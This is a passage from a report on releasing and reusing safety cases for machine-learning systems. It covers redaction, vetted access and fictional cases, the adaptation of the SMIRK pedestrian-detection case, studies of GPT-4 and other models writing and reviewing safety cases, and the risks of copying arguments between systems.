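Nuclear power has the longest record of publishing redacted safety cases. Habli and colleagues note that new nuclear systems in the UK need a safety case before approval. In the UK's Generic Design Assessment, regulators examine a reactor design before anyone settles the details of a particular site, and the designer publishes safety reports with sensitive passages removed. These reports show that a company can publish a long safety argument about a commercial design without revealing all its secrets. They don't show how to redact a data set or a trained model,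 where sensitive information may be spread throughout the file.

A useful redaction includes a description of what was removed. The cart's maker could replace two pages with a note such as "Detector architecture, two pages, trade secret, supports Goal 2". Readers would then know which claim to doubt. METR went further when it reviewed Anthropic's research and stated whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

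Vetted access lets a few outsiders check everything, but the public has to trust them. METR's work at Anthropic is a working precedent for AI risk reports, but less so for academic research on safety cases, because METR was assessing the company's claims rather than building a collection for others to study. AI Sweden's data sets are open to a wider group, but people qualify by belonging to a partner organisation rather than by proposing a particular study.

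The access agreement has to let researchers publish criticism, or the public gains very little from it. The agreement also affects the choice of licence, because an organisation can't share someone else's GPL code under a nondisclosure agreement. The organisation should therefore check for such code before promising confidentiality to its partners.

A fictional case can be completely open. Kansas State University has a case for a generic pain-medication pump, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance includes arguments for a hypothetical insulin pump. Neither was adapted from a company's confidential case. A company could adapt its own case by changing the product and the numbers while keeping the structure and the difficult decisions, but this is still only an idea.

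Invented evidence contains only the problems its author thought of. A reader of a real data set might discover that the cart's detector misses people in wheelchairs, but an author inventing the results could include that problem only if they already knew about it. The best fictional cases would therefore start from real failures and state which numbers are invented.

| Remedy | What readers can check | What they can't check | Working precedent | Still only proposed |
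|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The argument for a real system | Claims that rest on the missing parts | UK reactor designs; Anthropic's risk reports | A standard way to mark which claims each cut affects |
| Vetted access | Everything, if they are among the few | Anything the reviewers leave out, for everyone else | METR's reviews of AI companies | Regular access for researchers who study safety cases |
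| Fictional case | All the reasoning | Whether any real system is safe | Kansas State's pump; the SCSC group's insulin pump | A company's own case, rebuilt around a fictional product |

Redaction is probably best for the hospital cart's safety case, since little of the argument is secret. Vetted access suits a case about misuse. A fictional case is better for teaching than for checking whether a product is safe.

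### Where to put a released case

No existing repository is an obvious place to publish a complete safety case. The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform is the most active candidate. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes it as an open-source set of resources for developing and communicating assurance cases, designed with the University of York. The cases can cover ethical principles such as explainability as well as safety. A UK government case study, *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, describes them as structured, graphical arguments.

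Ecosyste.ms' index page *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* listed 29 stars, eight forks and 41 open issues for the platform's code repository, which was still receiving updates when the page last refreshed its data. These figures don't show how many finished cases people have stored on the platform, or whether any come with their evidence.

The University of Virginia's older collection of safety cases is harder to assess because its present state is unconfirmed. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005) examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies with common themes. The university's archive still lists their report under a permanent identifier. Authors can avoid similar uncertainty about their own cases by putting a fixed copy of the whole release in an institutional archive and using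 the project's website only for news and updates.

The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit has a larger collection, the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, with case studies from several sectors that show how organisations check AI systems in practice. A reader could use it to find a technique or an organisation to contact, but it is meant to illustrate techniques rather than distribute full safety cases.

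| Place | What it holds | Complete safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| TEA platform | Tools and resources for writing and sharing assurance cases | Number unconfirmed |
| University of Virginia's collection | Older safety cases | Present contents unconfirmed |
| UK government's portfolio | Case studies of assurance techniques | Not its purpose |
| SMIRK's code repository and AI Sweden | One case, with its images in a separate place | One, but only partners can download the images |

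Lee and colleagues' registry of verified safety cases is still only a proposal. Someone could start with a simple public list that gives each case's version, its licences and the parts that people can download. A researcher planning to recount SMIRK's detections would then learn before starting that the images are available only to AI Sweden's partners.

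## What others can do with a released case, and where reuse fails

People can adapt a released safety case to their own system, use it to test software, criticise it, or study it to find out whether safety cases work. Researchers have tried all of these to some extent, but mostly with small or partial cases.

### Adapting SMIRK to a model car

Sivakumar used SMIRK and AMLAS as models for the QCar's safety case. Others may have adapted SMIRK without announcing it, since its licence doesn't require users to report back.

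Sivakumar reused mostly the structure of SMIRK's safety case, keeping AMLAS's lettered artefacts and three of its argument patterns, and dividing the requirements into performance and robustness as SMIRK did. SMIRK recognises pedestrians in images, whereas the QCar's controller decides when to cross a junction, so Sivakumar had to write new content and could not use SMIRK's images and test results as evidence.

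The hazard analysis was new too. Under the method, which comes from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, the analyst lists the car's functions and combines each with guide words such as "too fast" or "unintended" to find possible malfunctions. The analyst then imagines each malfunction in different driving situations and rates each resulting hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Another team could apply this method to a different vehicle, but it would have to work out its own ratings.

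Reusing the structure of a safety case can hide gaps in its content. Under AMLAS, validation shows that the developers chose the right requirements, while integration tests show that the finished system meets them. Sivakumar cites the same four junction scenarios for both. But safe crossings, however many, can't show that the list of requirements is complete, and this list lacks a requirement about unintended acceleration.

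One robustness requirement is that the car "shall perform as expected in all the situations" it may encounter in its defined environment. It sets no number to test against, so it would fit almost any vehicle.

Sivakumar thinks the same approach could work for lane changes, motorway merging and parking, but didn't try any of them. Sivakumar also proposes a change impact analysis, in which the team works out which parts of the safety case a change affects and repeats only the affected stages. The thesis doesn't include one, but it could be sketched from SMIRK's published artefacts.

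### Extending SMIRK to night driving

Suppose a team wants SMIRK to work at night as well as in daylight, on the same country roads. It should start with the headlights. If they show a person in dark clothes only from 40 metres away, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 24 of those metres for hard braking. That leaves 16 metres, or 0.8 seconds, to recognise the person and get the brakes working.

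The car could therefore still stop in time, but the detector would probably fail the requirement to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, because it can't find people the camera doesn't capture. The team could lower the speed limit, add an infrared camera, or shorten the required distance at night and explain why that is safe. It has to choose before generating images, because the choice determines what they should show.

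The team would also have to retrain the autoencoder. It was trained on daylight images and rejects whatever differs too much from them, so it would probably reject many pedestrians at night even if the detector found them. After retraining, the team would have to check that it still rejects cubes and pyramids.

The table applies this to the 34 AMLAS artefacts.

| Stage | Can stay, or needs only a check | Needs renewing |
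|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Blank pattern; system safety requirements; system description; component description; component's safety requirements | Description of the environment; scoping argument |
| 2. Requirements | Blank pattern | ML safety requirements; validation results; requirements argument |
| 3. Data | Blank pattern | Data requirements and their justification; all three data sets; data generation log; validation results; data argument |
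| 4. Learning | Blank pattern | Model; development log; internal test results; learning argument |
| 5. Verification | Blank pattern | Verification results; verification log; verification argument |
| 6. Deployment | Blank pattern | Operational scenarios; log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results; deployment argument |

Only the six blank patterns are certain to stay the same. Four other artefacts need checking, and the remaining 24 need renewing. The system safety requirements are among the four because SMIRK's developers reasoned that the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian. At night the driver sees less too, so the team has to reconsider how dangerous a miss is.

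A team can sometimes renew an artefact by reusing parts of the old one. The scripts that produced the daylight scenes could produce night versions with the same eight people, if the simulator models headlights realistically. The team could also keep the rule that no person appears in more than one data set.

But the team would have to repeat the daylight tests too, because retraining changes the model. It should also set a separate limit for night driving. If half the test images showed daylight and half showed night, a detector that found 99% of pedestrians by day and 88% by night would average 93.5% and pass.

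### Can language models write a safety case?

Researchers also use published cases as reference answers for software that writes safety cases. Sivakumar asked GPT-4 to recreate the cases for an X-ray scanner like those at airports, an ML component that recognises road conditions from tyre noise, and a system that keeps a car in its lane. Some prompts explained the system, some the rules of GSN, some both and some neither. Running each prompt four times produced 48 safety cases.

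Sivakumar compared each case with the original in several ways. Two of the measures, one for wording and one for meaning, run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the closest match. Human assessors also rated how reasonable each case was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Reference case | Match in wording | Match in meaning | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre noise | 0.05 | 0.89 | 2.69 |
| X-ray scanner | 0.07 | 0.87 | 2.31 |
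| Lane keeping | 0.03 | 0.86 | 2.45 |

(The thesis prints 2 as the last average, but the four scores behind it average 2.45.)

Sivakumar concludes that GPT-4 can write at least moderately reasonable safety cases but still needs human experts. The high scores for meaning are weak support for this conclusion. For the tyre-noise component, GPT-4 scored 0.90 when the prompt explained neither the system nor GSN, and 0.88 when it explained the system. The measure may therefore mostly reflect whether the text sounds like a safety case. It would probably also score "the detector finds people in wheelchairs" and "the detector misses people in wheelchairs" as close in meaning, although the difference is important for safety in a hospital corridor.

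One prompt for the X-ray scanner gave GPT-4 the main claim, the two parts to discuss (the software and the timer interlock), and the evidence for each. The reference argument has one main claim, two sub-claims and four pieces of evidence, so GPT-4 mainly had to arrange what it had been given. This might be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 can work out what could go wrong with an X-ray scanner.

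Odu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo more structure by translating argument patterns from diagrams into short text statements, such as one saying that goal G0 is supported by strategy S0, and asking the models to fill in the blanks for a particular system. They varied what each prompt included, such as a description of the system or a finished example, and ran each experiment five times. They used the DeepMind eye-disease case as the finished example, which left four systems to test.

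The study found that the models could produce safety cases that followed the patterns but sometimes got the relationships between a pattern's parts wrong. It recommends a semi-automatic approach in which people check the results.

### Can they review one?

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four language models to find flaws in four published assurance cases, using criteria from the GSN standard. The criteria cover whether a reader can follow the argument and whether it is correctly structured, complete, unambiguous and able to withstand criticism. Some prompts only described the task. Others added step-by-step instructions, and some of these also included a finished review of a fifth case.

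This produced 960 reviews. Two researchers agreed on guidelines, and one of them rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. The last two columns show results with both instructions and an example.

| Model | Overall, basic prompt | Overall, instructions and example | Informativeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
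| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The better prompts helped every model, but the reviews were still much more informative than useful. A model can explain in detail a problem that the developer doesn't have. For instance, the reviews flagged documents that a case mentioned but that the models hadn't been given.

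The models also graded the cases. Their average grades were similar, but they agreed on individual cases barely more than chance would predict. A developer who asked two of them whether a case was ready could easily get different answers.

Yu and colleagues couldn't calculate how many of the real flaws each model found, or how many of the reported flaws were real. Both calculations need a reliable list of the flaws in each case, and Yu and colleagues say no such list is public. Testing a reviewer on a released safety case therefore also requires someone to review the case thoroughly and publish the results.

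SMIRK would be a good first test of whether a model can find flaws in a safety case, because some of its flaws are already known. Its argument cites the safety cage as evidence that the safety cage works, and its documents give two different limits for repeated misses. Researchers could count how many of these flaws a model finds, but the count could overstate the model's ability if its training data described them.

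### Ten cases, many of them fragments

Together, the three studies use ten different published cases, including those that served only as examples. Most are small. The largest, for the lane-keeping system, has 76 elements, and the X-ray argument has fewer than ten. Both are much smaller than an air-traffic safety case with 500 pages and 400 supporting documents. A tool that works on 76 elements might still fail to detect contradictions between distant pages of a case that long.

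Partial cases also make it hard to tell a good review from a bad one. Some claims in the security case for the instant-messaging server have no support because the original paper had no room for it. A model that reports the missing support is correct about the printed diagram but may be wrong about the full argument. With a complete case, a reviewer could check the supporting documents.

All three studies also come from Alvine Boaye Belle's research group, and some of the cases appear in more than one of them. Other cases may have been in the models' training data. Yu and colleagues included the recent safety case for Baidu Apollo partly because of this risk, though that case comes from the same group. The models tested are now well behind the best available. Newer ones would probably do better, but testing them on the same small cases wouldn't show whether they can handle a large one.

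### What critics find, and what happens next

Human reviewers of released cases, such as Chowdhury and Greenwell's team, have mostly found fallacies and unexplained steps in the reasoning, which they can spot without test data. With SMIRK, they can also find problems in the results, such as how often the autoencoder rejects the construction worker.

A published criticism doesn't necessarily lead to a correction. In the safety case for the pain-medication pump, two different claims are labelled G3, and several other labels also appear twice. Odu and colleagues relabelled the duplicates in their own copy. Yu and colleagues later used a version that kept the duplicates, partly to test whether the models would detect them. Both choices were sensible, but there are now two versions of the same safety case, and a reader who finds one may not know about the other.

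The duplicate labels also caused a new mistake. Two claims are labelled G3, and the one about giving the patient too little medication has evidence under it, while the one about giving too much has none. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the missing evidence for the claim about too much medication, but Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both claims. Someone reading quickly could make the same mistake.

### Finding out whether safety cases work

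Habli and colleagues ask whether safety cases in general, rather than any particular one, make systems safer than other ways of spending the same money. They conclude that the evidence is poor, which is a notable admission because two of the three co-wrote AMLAS.

They name the lack of public examples as one obstacle to better research, along with data that organisations can't share, a lack of controlled studies, little funding and the amount of work involved. Publishing more cases would therefore help but wouldn't be enough.

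Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare three ways of justifying the safety of aircraft software: a safety case with an explicit argument, a detailed hazard log, and the standard documents that aviation rules require. The researchers would first look for changes in how well engineers understand how the software could cause an accident. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

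Habli and colleagues present a hypothesis to test, that the effect of a more rigorous argument depends on the system. It might make little difference for ordinary wheel-braking software, which engineers know well. It might help much more with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground, because the problem is newer.

Accidents are rare, so it is difficult to tell from accident counts whether safety cases reduce them. Suppose a fleet averages two software-related safety events every five years, and has only one in the five years after the manufacturer introduces safety cases. That 50% drop is weak evidence that the safety cases helped, because the fleet would have one event or none about 41% of the time even if they made no difference. Researchers would need data from many fleets or many years, or evidence about the steps between introducing safety cases and reducing accidents.

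Habli and colleagues therefore want theories that explain each step by which a safety case is supposed to reduce harm. One such theory might be that writing down a requirement leads engineers to test it, find a weakness and fix it. An open case can show where this process fails. SMIRK's inspectors added a requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but the team still overlooked the results for the construction worker.

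One example can't show how often this happens in industry. Habli and colleagues warn that a case used only for illustration "has explanatory value, but no external validity", meaning it can show how a method works but not whether it would give the same results elsewhere. This applies to most of the open cases, including the QCar's. SMIRK's developers worked with companies, but their system brakes only in a simulator, so it has no road safety record to use as evidence for or against safety cases.

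### When people copy the wrong thing

A copied argument can look right and still be false. Suppose another manufacturer copies the safety case of a hospital cart that drives at 1 metre per second, but its own cart drives at 2. The original cart needed at most 0.7 metres to stop, within its limit of 1 metre. With the same brakes and weight, the new cart will need between 1.4 and 2.8 metres, depending on how far the original cart travelled before its brakes took effect. The detector also gets half as many images before the cart reaches a person. The new cart would therefore hit people, even if its safety case kept every sentence about stopping and detection from the original.

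The original case states the speed limit, so a careful reader would notice the problem. The new manufacturer could make it harder to miss by writing beside each copied claim which facts made it true for the old cart and whether they are true for the new one.

Copying can also make a number look better supported than it is. SMIRK's developers took their 93% detection limit from an example in AMLAS without explaining why that limit was safe. A third team that copies the limit from SMIRK can cite two sources for it, but neither source justifies it.

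Readers may also copy what a released case leaves out. Sivakumar and Odu both skipped the AMLAS stages on data, learning and verification, so a reader could conclude that half of AMLAS is enough for a finished system, although bad training data can still make such a system unsafe.

Keeping safety cases secret wouldn't prevent any of this. Engineers also copy from old cases within their own companies, where fewer people can spot a mistake. If a case is public, critics can publish its flaws, and its authors can add warnings for the next reader. Warnings help only if people look for them, so the authors should put them in the safety case itself.

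Test results rarely transfer to another system, as the night-driving example shows, but the tests themselves can often be reused. Another team could run SMIRK's braking scenarios with a different detector, or also test on people who don't appear in the training images. The maker of the faster cart could repeat the original 200 brake stops at the new speed, and would soon find that the copied claim was false.
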